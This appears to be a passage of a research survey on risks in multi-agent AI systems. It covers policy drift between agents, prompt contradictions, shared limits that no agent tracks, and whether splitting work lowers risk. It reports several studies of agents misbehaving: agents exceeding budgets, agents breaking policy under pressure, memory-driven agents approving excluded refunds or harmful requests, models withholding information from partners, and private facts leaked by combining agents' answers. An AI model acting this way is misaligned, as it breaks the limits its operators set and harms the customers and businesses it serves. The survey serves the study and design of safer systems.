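
Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not be enough. In their tests, a change to ChatDev's instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 points, and a change to its workflow raised it by 15.6 points.

More recent results show that stronger models do lose less. In the experiments on the collaboration tax, the weakest models lost about half their solo score, while GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs on the constraint puzzles. But the puzzles were so easy for GPT-5 that these results are weak evidence about harder work. Pairing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano lowered the score further, to between 0.71 and 0.76.

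The gap has narrowed in coding as well, partly because models have improved. CooperBench (2026), a follow-up from the same project, tested GPT-5.5 on the original tasks. One agent succeeded 56% of the time, and two equal partners succeeded 51% of the time. But these partners could also fetch each other's code, which the original pairs could not. A team in which one agent led and merged the work reached 61%.

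*Relic* (2026) compared different arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 47 of these tasks. A single agent succeeded on 26, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair organized by the Relic system on 28. The ordinary pair did half as well as the single agent, as in the original study with older models. Better organization closed this gap, but 28 and 26 are too close to show that the organized pair was better than the single agent.

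Even with GPT-5.5, merging the work was harder than writing it. In 87% of the lead agent's failures, the combined code didn't run. Among the equal partners, 32% of pairs ended up with identical code, because the agents copied each other's work until both had the same feature and had lost the other one.

Outside coding, *CoCoBench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol on planning tasks in simulated physical environments. The average success rate across all the models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Communication only partly made up for the lack of a central view of the situation.

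A more capable agent won't necessarily share what it knows. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), several widely used models understood a task but withheld information from their partners, even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it and had been told to maximize the group's revenue. A small reward for sharing helped these models, while explicit procedures helped other models that had not understood what to do.

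Dividing the information still caused errors with gpt-6-sol in one of Heng's experiments, which involved matching terms from several technical vocabularies. A single agent that saw all the proposed matches left no contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a contradiction, and checking the pairs one at a time found none of them. A check of the whole network found and removed all nine, but it also deleted 47 matches and slightly lowered overall accuracy.

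When necessary information is missing, a stronger model can't make up for it by reasoning. Heng gave gpt-6-sol 40 logs of changes to a shared setting and asked which version was current. It answered all 40 correctly when it could see the last event. With that event hidden and three answers possible, it got between 12 and 17 right, about the same as guessing, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with a reviewer or took a majority vote. It got all 40 right again when it was given either one sentence naming the current version or a tool that could look up the hidden event.

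In a later test with 80 logs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 also failed when the event was hidden. Haiku answered as if the event had changed nothing in 76 of the 80 logs.

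## How do the rules held by separate agents drift apart or leave gaps?

Policy drift occurs when agents come to apply different versions or readings of the same policy. This can happen when a rule change doesn't reach every agent. Suppose an engineer gives the payments agent the refund shop's new 14-day limit for complaints but forgets to update the intake agent. The intake agent will keep promising refunds that the payments agent refuses.

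In a policy gap, every agent follows its own rule correctly, but the combined result breaks the policy because no agent's rule covers the combination. Engineers can repair drift by making the agents' rules agree, but this won't close a gap, because identical rules can all leave out the same thing.

### Copies of the same code

Programmers have long had this trouble with copied code. When they paste a passage into several places, a later correction to one copy may never reach the others. Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009), in *Do Code Clones Matter?*, measured the effects of such copying in five systems already in use. Three belonged to the reinsurer Munich Re, one belonged to the life insurer LV 1871, and the fifth was the open-source program Sysiphus. They used software to find groups of near-identical passages and removed the false matches by hand. They then asked each system's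 developers whether the differences between copies were deliberate and, if not, whether they were faults.

| System | Groups of copies | Inconsistent | Inconsistent by accident | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Munich Re) | 286 | 159 | 51 | 19 |
| B (Munich Re) | 160 | 89 | 29 | 18 |
| C (Munich Re) | 326 | 179 | 66 | 42 |
| D (LV 1871) | 352 | 151 | 15 | 5 |
| Sysiphus | 303 | 146 | 42 | 23 |
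| Total | 1,427 | 724 | 203 | 107 |

On average across the five systems, 52% of the groups were inconsistent, and 28% of those were inconsistent by accident. About half of the accidental inconsistencies were faults. Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, and another 44 caused behaviour users could notice. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers counted a difference as deliberate and harmless whenever the developers couldn't decide.

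System D had far fewer accidents. Its maintainers routinely searched for other copies before changing a passage. However, its original developers had left, so more of its doubtful cases may have been counted as deliberate, which would make accidents look rarer. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) found faults in 17% of the inconsistent copies in three other systems. The developers of those systems had changed most of the copies together, and some apparently knew where the copies were. Copies seem to do less harm when the people who change them know the others exist. In the refund shop, three teams own the three sets of instructions, so an engineer on one team may not know what the other two sets contain.

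### One policy in several files

No study seems to have tracked how far the versions of one policy held by a group of deployed agents drift apart. The closest measurements come from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Different agents read different files. Claude Code, for example, reads CLAUDE.md, while several others read AGENTS.md.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 software projects. Among the more popular projects that had such files, 42.2% kept them in two or more formats. The paper compares 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic and reports that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking program, one file requires agents to check code formatting with a tool called Prettier, while the other requires Biome. Some of these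 differences may be deliberate, as most were in the clone study, so 16.1% is not an error rate.

Files also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first saving them. Some of those files may still have been correct. But in the project for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, an instruction to update a document remained for 24 days after developers deleted that document.

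When developers do change the rules, they often respond to one mistake at a time. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners, who said they changed rules mainly to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. If each of the shop's teams corrects only the agent that made the mistake, the three sets of instructions will diverge even though each correction is sensible.

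If engineers update agents one at a time, the agents' rules will be inconsistent for a while, however careful the engineers are. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that *N* agents in the middle of an update can be in 2^*N* combinations of old and new versions. The shop's three agents have eight possible combinations, and its engineers have probably tested only the all-old and all-new ones. Software can also silently replace a correct setting, as it did in some of the connected systems that Tang and colleagues studied.

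Similar mismatches have turned up between working agents. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a data-analysis platform on which two agents could use different versions of the same definitions. Agents could also call the same part of a factory "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". These observations come from a single platform.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested what happens when agents act on an old copy of a policy. In 240 tests, agents using a saved copy broke the current policy 120 times and took none of the 120 actions it allowed. Agents that reread the policy first broke it once and took all 120 allowed actions. The 50% violation rate comes from how the experimenters balanced the tests, since real policies rarely reverse half of their permissions at once. The results still show that an old copy causes errors in both directions, so the shop would refuse some valid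 refunds and pay some invalid ones.

### Contradictions inside one prompt

A single agent can also hold conflicting copies of a rule. In March 2026, *Arbiter* reported an analysis of the system prompt for Claude Code, which was then 1,490 lines long. The analysis divided the prompt into 56 blocks, compared them and found 21 problems:

- Four were direct contradictions, all between the instructions for the to-do list and those for saving and submitting code.
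- Thirteen were overlaps, in which the prompt stated one rule in two or three places with slightly different wording. The rule that the agent must read a file before editing it appeared three times.
- Two were unclear priorities, and two were dependencies that the prompt didn't state.

The overlapping rules were still compatible, but if an engineer changed one and missed the others, the rules within a single agent would drift apart. Simple checks of scope and wording could have found 20 of the 21 problems. Users see no error when two instructions contradict each other, because the model follows one of them.

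The analysis covered only the text of the prompt, so it can't show how often the contradictions caused mistakes. One person labelled the 21 problems, and no second person checked the labels. The paper also lists 152 looser findings, which language models produced by reading three companies' prompts. According to a correction in October 2026, nobody had recorded a verdict on each of those findings, so they are much weaker evidence.

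Giving one agent all the rules puts them in one document, where an engineer can compare them, but the rules may still conflict.

### One text, several readings

Agents can disagree even when they have identical instructions. Amazon's return policy accepts items in "unused condition", which leaves open whether shoes that a customer has tried on count as used. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 cases, made by pairing each of 40 return requests that depended on unclear clauses like this one with ten simulated customers. The possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and passing the case to a person.

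All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the cases, and in 13.3% they reached four different outcomes. Part of this disagreement was random. When the researchers ran the same model repeatedly on the same case, two runs agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 but only 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. The shop could therefore give all its agents the same model and the same text and still get different decisions.

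The researchers chose cases with no single right answer, and human annotators disagreed about them too, so the figures don't apply to ordinary refunds. Replacing each unclear clause with a definite rule improved the agents' adherence to the policy by only 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

Models also differ in how strictly they read general principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's written specification for its models' behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Any two models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Models agree even less on very broad rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found two rules on which a panel of five models failed to agree in more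 than 85% of scenarios. One required a response to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit".

The wording of a rule also matters. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded policies and found that some of the models' verdicts changed, mostly on different cases for different models. Even adding irrelevant text, such as version numbers and review committee notes, reversed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. If each of the shop's teams writes the 14-day rule in its own words, the agents may apply it differently even though a person would see no difference in meaning.

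### A new model under the same rules

The shop might also replace the model behind one agent and keep its instructions. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested such replacements with three models. Each model received the same rules, role description and invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. It then made decisions in 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Many scenarios included pressure, such as a deadline or a manager's request. The researchers challenged each decision and counted the model's choice after the challenge.

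Gemma4-31B complied with the rules 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would therefore more than double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant, and the difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not significant. Running the same model again changed its compliance rate by at most 0.8 percentage points.

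Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. All three models expressed a strong commitment to the policy in every run, so an engineer who only asked the agents about the policy would have noticed no difference. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models, so text that corrects one of the shop's agents may do little for another.

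A model's supplier can also change it without any action by the shop. One engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said a new model version could make an entire system better or worse even though the team had changed nothing.

### Memory and local goals

Some agents store lessons from past tasks and consult them later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that this can weaken an agent's safety behaviour and teach it shortcuts that coincided with past success. If the payments agent's memory showed that generous refunds earned high ratings, it might start approving claims that the rules exclude. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experience only from harmless tasks, yet became more likely to carry out harmful requests. Their safety declined early, and no model returned to its original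 level.

Both studies compared agents with their own earlier behaviour. Two agents that start with the same rules but handle different customers would presumably collect different memories and begin to follow different rules, but that is an inference. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose memory turns "do not delete outside auth" (the folder of login code) into "clean up irrelevant files". It argues that such changes are a general problem for groups of agents, but does not measure how often they occur.

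Agents can also drift together. Reid and colleagues describe agents that keep adapting to each other until their shared understanding of a task differs from what its owner meant. Comparing the agents with each other would not reveal this drift, because they agree. Reid and colleagues add that existing tests measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong belief from others, but not how firmly it then holds it.

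The teams that own the agents may add goals of their own. A customer-service team judged by satisfaction scores might tell its agent to be as helpful as possible, while a finance team might tell its agent to prevent losses. The closest evidence comes from Borkakoty and colleagues, who gave agents different personalities under the same return policy. In all four models, agents told to be direct refused more refunds than those told to be very helpful. The effect was modest, but the experiment varied only the agents' manner, so a goal tied to a bonus might have a larger effect on how a team writes its instructions.

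### A limit that no agent counts

A gap can remain even if all these sources of drift disappear. Suppose the shop now sells furniture and has three payments agents, one each for goods, delivery charges and compensation. Its policy requires a person to approve any request that costs the shop more than $500, and each agent has the instruction "refuse payments above $500". A customer's furniture arrives late and damaged, and each agent approves $400. All three have followed their instructions, but the shop has paid $1,200 on one request without a person's approval.

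If *n* agents each check that their own payment *aᵢ* is no more than *L*, the policy they should be enforcing is

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ* ≤ *L*

but their checks allow a total of up to *nL*, or $1,500 here. Lowering each agent's limit to *L*/*n*, about $167, would close the gap. It would also send a simple $400 refund for one broken chair to a person, although the policy allows it. To avoid that, something has to keep count of the total, like the ledger that Heng tested.

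Agents may exceed a shared budget even when each can see the total, if they act at the same time. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overspending, 11 of which followed this pattern. It reproduced the problem with three subagents and a cap of 60 units. Each subagent checked the budget before any of the others had spent anything, found enough left and went ahead. Together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 runs. When each subagent had to reserve units before starting, no run exceeded the cap.

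*Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, prevents this kind of double spending by subtracting a subagent's allowance from the delegating agent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by delegating. Engineers therefore have to test the code that enforces the total budget as carefully as they test the agents.

Gaps can also depend on when a check takes place. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that requires a manager's approval for customers with more than $250,000 in past losses. One agent reads a document showing $210,000, and the application passes the check. Another agent, which doesn't have the rule, later adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000. Nothing repeats the check, so the agent with the rule never sees the final total.

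In another of their examples, applications with three or more irregularities must go to a specialist. An application arrives with four. One agent corrects an address, another removes a duplicate and a third dismisses a small discrepancy, so only one irregularity remains and no specialist sees the case. Each decision is defensible, and none alone would have brought the count below three. The count falls below three when the second agent acts, so which agent appears to be at fault depends on the order in which they act.

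These insurance cases are illustrations, but *Arbiter* found a similar gap in the published code of Gemini CLI. One part lets users save their preferences. Another part summarizes the conversation when the context fills up, but its fixed format has no field for them, so the summary drops them. Both parts work as their designers specified. Google fixed a related fault in the summarizer in January 2026 but did not add the missing field.

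### Permitted answers that reveal a private fact

Information can add up across agents, as money can. Suppose one agent will match customer numbers to names, another will list what each customer number bought, and a third will discuss insurance claims. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which someone combines answers like these to work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one, although no agent revealed that.

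Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios in which a questioner had to combine several agents' answers to reach a fact, which was private in some scenarios and harmless in others. They tried several defences. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of private scenarios in which the questioner failed completely, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded.

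| Model behind the agents | Ordinary reasoning | Each agent infers the questioner's aim | Agents pool their histories and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With ordinary reasoning, the Qwen agents failed to protect the private fact in 68.9% of scenarios, and harmless questions succeeded at the same rate. Gemini's two rates also matched. These agents seem not to have distinguished private combinations from harmless ones, and in some scenarios where the private fact appeared protected, the questioner may have just made a mistake.

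Giving each agent a list of sensitive combinations barely improved Qwen's protection, which rose to 35.8%. An agent with the list still has no record of which pieces the other agents have already disclosed. Pooling the agents' histories fixes this, but it also gives each agent access to conversations it would not see under least privilege.

Pooling may not explain all of the improvement, because a single refusal was enough to block an answer. When one Qwen agent voted several times alone under the same rule, without seeing the others' histories, it protected 97.1% of the private facts and allowed 57.4% of the harmless answers. The average of these two figures was about as good as with pooling.

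The researchers also gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers. Real attackers would have to work out the plan themselves, so the leakage rates are close to a worst case for these scenarios.

### When two rules apply at once

Agents can also have several rules that apply to the same case and conflict. Computer scientists studied such conflicts in the rules that automated managers used to run large networks. *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1993) proposed ways to prevent and resolve them, and *Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) described a tool for finding them. The researchers distinguished authorization policies, which permit or forbid an action, from obligation policies, which require a manager to take an action or refrain from it.

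One rule may require or permit an action that another forbids. Two permissions can also conflict even when they look compatible. If one rule lets a manager sign cheques and another lets the same manager approve payments, the two together break separation of duty. A tool that compared the two permissions would miss this conflict unless it also checked them against that principle.

Rules can conflict when they cover some of the same people or objects. Lupu and Sloman thought it neither possible nor desirable to prevent all such overlaps, and many are harmless. A system therefore needs a way to decide which rule takes precedence.

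Suppose the shop's customer-service team requires a refund for any order that is two weeks late, and its finance team forbids refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud. The rules conflict when a customer under investigation has a late order. *Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management* (Lupu and Sloman, 1999) discusses several ways to decide which rule takes precedence. If prohibitions always take precedence, an honest customer may wait weeks for her money, and if obligations do, the shop may pay a fraudster. Choosing the more specific rule doesn't help, because neither is a narrower case of the other. Many late orders involve no investigation, and many investigations involve no late order. The shop could give every rule a numbered priority, but each team might give its own rules the highest priority.

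Neither team's rule determines which of these methods is right. Somebody with authority over both teams has to choose, and the choice depends on which mistake the shop would rather make. The same is true when several agents vote on a claim. Suppose three agents each wrongly accept 10% of bad claims and wrongly refuse 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent:

| How the shop combines the votes | Bad claims paid | Good claims refused |
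|---|---|---|
| Any refusal blocks the refund | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| The majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any approval releases the refund | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Real models' errors are correlated, which would bring the three rows closer together, but the shop would still have to pick one.

The shop would also have to apply the same rule of precedence to every agent. If the customer-service agent puts obligations first and the payments agent puts prohibitions first, one will promise the customer with the late order a refund and the other will refuse it. If the shop writes no rule of precedence, the model behind each agent will settle such conflicts case by case, as Claude Code's model had to when deciding whether to use its to-do list.

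## When does splitting lower total risk?

Suppose a single agent gets 10% of the refund shop's requests wrong, and the shop divides the work among four agents that each fail in only 1% of cases. The four look much safer, but each pair of agents that exchanges information has an interface that can also fail. If any one failure ruins the request and the failures are independent, the total failure rate is

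1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *q*)^*m*

where *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and *m* interfaces each fail with probability *q*. The table uses invented rates, with every interface failing 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Failure rate of each agent | Interfaces | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Four agents, every pair connected | 1% | 6 | 9.6% |
| Four agents in a chain | 1% | 3 | 6.8% |
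| Eight agents, every pair connected | 0.5% | 28 | 27.5% |
| Eight agents in a chain | 0.5% | 7 | 10.5% |

Four fully connected agents carry only slightly less total risk than one. Eight carry almost three times the risk of one, because they have 28 interfaces, one for each pair. Eight agents have only seven interfaces if they are arranged in a chain or as an orchestrator with seven subagents.

Small changes in the interface failure rate can reverse the result. Four fully connected agents do worse than the single agent once each interface fails more than about 1.1% of the time. For eight agents, the threshold is about 0.23%.

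The benefit also depends on how reliable each agent becomes. If the shop split the job into four equal pieces and agents made errors at the same rate as before, each agent would fail 2.6% of the time and together they would fail 10% of the time, before counting failures at the interfaces. The 1% in the table assumes that an agent does its share far more reliably when it has nothing else to do. That may be true if the original agent had too many tools, but *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* suggests that performance declines mainly with the number of dependent steps, which splitting a job doesn't necessarily reduce.

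### Nearly separate parts

A designer can keep interfaces few only if the work allows it. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called systems that allow this nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts.

His example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be almost equally warm after several hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. In a matrix of heat flow rates between cubicles, the large numbers form a block for each room, and the numbers outside the blocks are close to zero.

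In such a system, each part behaves almost independently for a while. Over longer periods, its behavior depends on the other parts only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change. If the refund shop's work were like this, its agents would seldom need to consult each other, and a short summary would be enough when they did. The kettle complaint doesn't fit this pattern, because the right decision depends on combining details from the message, the order and the delivery.

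A link that is weak on average can also matter a great deal in a particular case. The number of kettles delivered is irrelevant to most refund requests but decisive for this one. Simon noticed a similar problem with outlines, in which people tend to lose the relations between details that belong under different headings.

Simon also argued for building things from stable parts, using the example of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each assembles watches of 1,000 pieces and has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a piece. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption, so he completes only 44 watches per million attempts. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten groups into a larger one, and then joins ten of those into a watch. He loses only a few pieces' work at each interruption, so Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

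Hora's advantage comes from saving finished work. A single agent can do the same by storing each result once software has checked it. The calculation also leaves out interface failures, because it assumes that the finished groups always fit together.

### What the independence assumption hides

Real failures are not independent, but this doesn't always make a divided system worse. In the model, any one failure ruins a request, so the total failure rate is lowest when failures coincide. If all ten possible failures of the four connected agents affected the same requests, the total would be 1% instead of 9.6%. If no two affected the same request, it would be 10%, the sum of the separate rates. Agents that share an AI model may well fail on the same confusing requests. This overlap makes a reviewing agent less useful, because it misses the mistakes it shares with the agent it reviews.

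The rates also depend on each other, which is a more serious problem. The payments agent may fail in 1% of tests when the reports it receives are correct, but far more often when they are misleading. Engineers who measure each agent separately will miss this increase unless they include it in the interface rate, which is much harder to measure.

The model also treats every failure as final, although a later agent may correct an earlier agent's mistake. It gives only an average, which can hide clusters of failures. If an engineer updates the refund rule in one agent but not another, hundreds of requests may go wrong in a day after months without trouble.

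### How many findings reach the top agent?

A model with measured values comes from Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*. A task requires *N* separate findings, such as facts from web pages. Each agent receives a number of items, *b*, and passes on a summary. The chance that any one item survives is

*r*(*b*) = *C* × *b*^(−*δ*)

*C* is the chance that a lone item survives, and *δ* measures how quickly the chance falls as items compete for attention. In a system with one tier, a single agent receives all *N* findings. With *k* tiers, each agent receives *N*^(1/*k*) items, and a finding has to survive *k* summaries. It also depends on *k* − 1 instructions from one agent to another, each of which the recipient follows correctly with probability *μ*. The expected number of findings in the final answer is then

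*Y* = *C*^*k* × *μ*^(*k* − 1) × *N*^(1 − *δ*)

The last factor doesn't depend on the number of tiers. Smaller contexts preserve a larger share of what each agent reads, but the findings pass through more contexts, and the two effects cancel. Each added tier still causes a loss, because neither *C* nor *μ* can exceed 1.

Rong He estimated *C* = 0.571, *μ* = 0.939 and *δ* = 0.34. With these values, if a task has 100 findings, each has about a 12% chance of surviving in a flat system, so an average of 11.9 reach the final answer. With two tiers, ten subagents each summarize ten findings for the top agent. A finding has a 26% chance of surviving each summary, but it has to survive two of them, and the subagent must have understood its instructions, so an average of only 6.4 findings reach the final answer.

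The second tier cuts the number of items entering the top agent's context from 100 to 10. A subagent's context disappears when its job ends, along with any false statement or malicious text that its summary leaves out. The top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so an error there can affect every later decision. Removing the error also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process everything after it again.

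If each item has a 1% chance of being wrong, the top agent's context contains no errors 37% of the time in the flat system and 90% of the time with two tiers. The 90% is probably too high, because the calculation gives a summary of ten findings the same chance of being wrong as a single finding. The ten summaries would contain about 25 findings, and by the same formula all of those would be correct 78% of the time, which is still much better than 37%. Rong He derived this protection from the model and did not measure it, and acknowledges that one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't ruin a task.

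### How far to trust the measurements

Rong He measured *C* when an agent read search results, not when one agent reported to another. The data came from 16,082 searches in recorded research sessions. A result counted as surviving if the agent's next turn included the result's address or distinctive words from its title. The result survived in 57.1% of the 550 searches that returned only one. The agent may have ignored many of the other results because they were useless, but the measure still counts them as losses.

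Reports between agents could preserve much more or much less, since fact attenuation varied greatly between models in Li and Wang's simulated bank. If *C* were 0.95, the difference would be much smaller, with the flat system delivering 19.8 findings and the two-tier system 17.7.

Competition between items also works differently over short and long periods. Immediately after a search, agents mentioned about a third of the results, whether it returned 5 or 41. Rong He found the steeper decline, with *δ* = 0.34, by counting whether an agent ever used a source as its context filled up over a whole session. A subagent with a short job might avoid most of that decline. After ten-result searches, agents mentioned 35% of the results. If both tiers kept that share of their ten items, the two-tier system would deliver 11.8 findings, almost the same as the flat one. This calculation mixes two kinds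 of measurement, but it shows that the apparent loss of half the findings is far from certain.

The estimate of *μ* comes from the MAST traces, mostly from one framework in which the number of handoffs varied enough to reveal a pattern. It implies that about one instruction in sixteen goes wrong. That may be too pessimistic, both because failing runs tend to involve more handoffs and because a subagent that misunderstands its instructions may still return something useful.

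Cost is another reason to divide large jobs. A single agent's bill rises faster than the number of findings because the model processes a growing context at every step, so subagents with shorter contexts can examine more material on the same budget. Rong He calculates that two tiers deliver more findings than one for the same money once a task exceeds about 403 findings. Without the loss from misunderstood instructions, the threshold would be 246.

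Most jobs seem to be much smaller. In recorded sessions of two coding agents, the median number of tool results was 22 for Claude Code and 40 for Codex. Only 7.8% of the sessions used a subagent. When agents delegated, they usually did so early, and they were slightly less likely to delegate when their context was fuller. They therefore don't seem to delegate in response to a filling context, which is the problem subagents are supposed to solve.

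### Which tasks gain from more agents?

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* treats findings as interchangeable, but tasks differ in how well they divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and layout. The researchers gave each arrangement the same tools and the same total amount of reasoning. They compared a single agent with four layouts:

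- Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- An orchestrator assigns work and checks the results.
- Agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents message each other.

The table shows the best and worst results the paper reports for each set of tasks. The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

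| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best divided layout | Worst divided layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (independent) |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
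| Crafting in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and layouts, splitting made almost no difference (−0.3%). The most extreme results fit Simon's account. In financial analysis, one agent could study news about regulation, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and an orchestrator could combine their conclusions. In the crafting game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The divided system used separate agents for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the crafting required real work.

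Messages between agents also use up part of a fixed budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with an orchestrator took 27.7, and a hybrid team took 44.3, so the teams could do less reasoning in each turn.

The paper's most robust finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. Above a single-agent success rate of about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. This threshold is only a rough guide, since debate improved results on workplace tasks where a single agent scored 62.9%, while an orchestrator worsened them on command-line tasks where a single agent scored 34.4%. If the pattern holds for newer models, fewer tasks will benefit from extra agents as single agents improve. But the finding is about benchmark success rather than risk, and a shop might accept slightly fewer correct refunds to prevent a large theft.

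### How errors spread

The same paper reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and that an orchestrator reduced this to 4.4. These figures estimate, from the logs, the extra work that coordination failures caused within a run. Failure rates differed much less. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%, and agents with an orchestrator failed 53.7%. After the researchers accounted for other differences between the layouts, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

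The paper's breakdown of errors is more useful for judging whether splitting shifts risk from one kind of error to another. A single agent omitted necessary context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. It also reduced contradictions to 9.1%, from a range of 12.3% to 18.7%. Coordination failures, which a single agent can't have, appeared in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid layout, where accumulated calculation errors were also more common than with a single agent. An orchestrator that checks the work can therefore remove more errors of these kinds than its interfaces add, but more complicated communication can lose that benefit.

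An older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when one member of a team is faulty. It used six multi-agent systems, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly.

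| Layout | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy, with a higher-level agent over others that talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat, with agents talking as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear, with each agent passing work to the next | 23.7% |

The hierarchy did best with both models and both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain than the ranking, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchy.

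A chain has the fewest interfaces in the accounting model, but it was the most fragile in the experiment. The model assumes that every failure is fatal, while the experiment allowed recovery. In the hierarchies, a higher-level agent often saw several answers to the same question and could reject a bad one. The refund shop's agents each do a different job, so adding an orchestrator would not give it that protection unless some of the work were also done twice.

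In two systems, programming scores also fell further when the errors came from an agent that assigned work than from one that carried it out. Subagents may have no way to catch an orchestrator's mistakes, while the orchestrator can catch theirs.

Huang and colleagues also tried letting every agent challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to correct messages. In one three-agent chain, where a faulty agent had reduced the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3, the two measures together raised it to 75.0. However, the inspector's job was easier because the experimenters had planted the mistakes, and a model is probably worse at spotting errors that it would make itself.

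### Comparisons at equal cost

Extra computation can make a divided system look better than it is. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that required combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two question sets for a single agent and two of the five multi-agent layouts.

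| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Single agent | Chain of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models had too little room to reason properly. At higher limits, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best, and it used fewer tokens than the teams. Debate almost matched the single agent at the largest limit.

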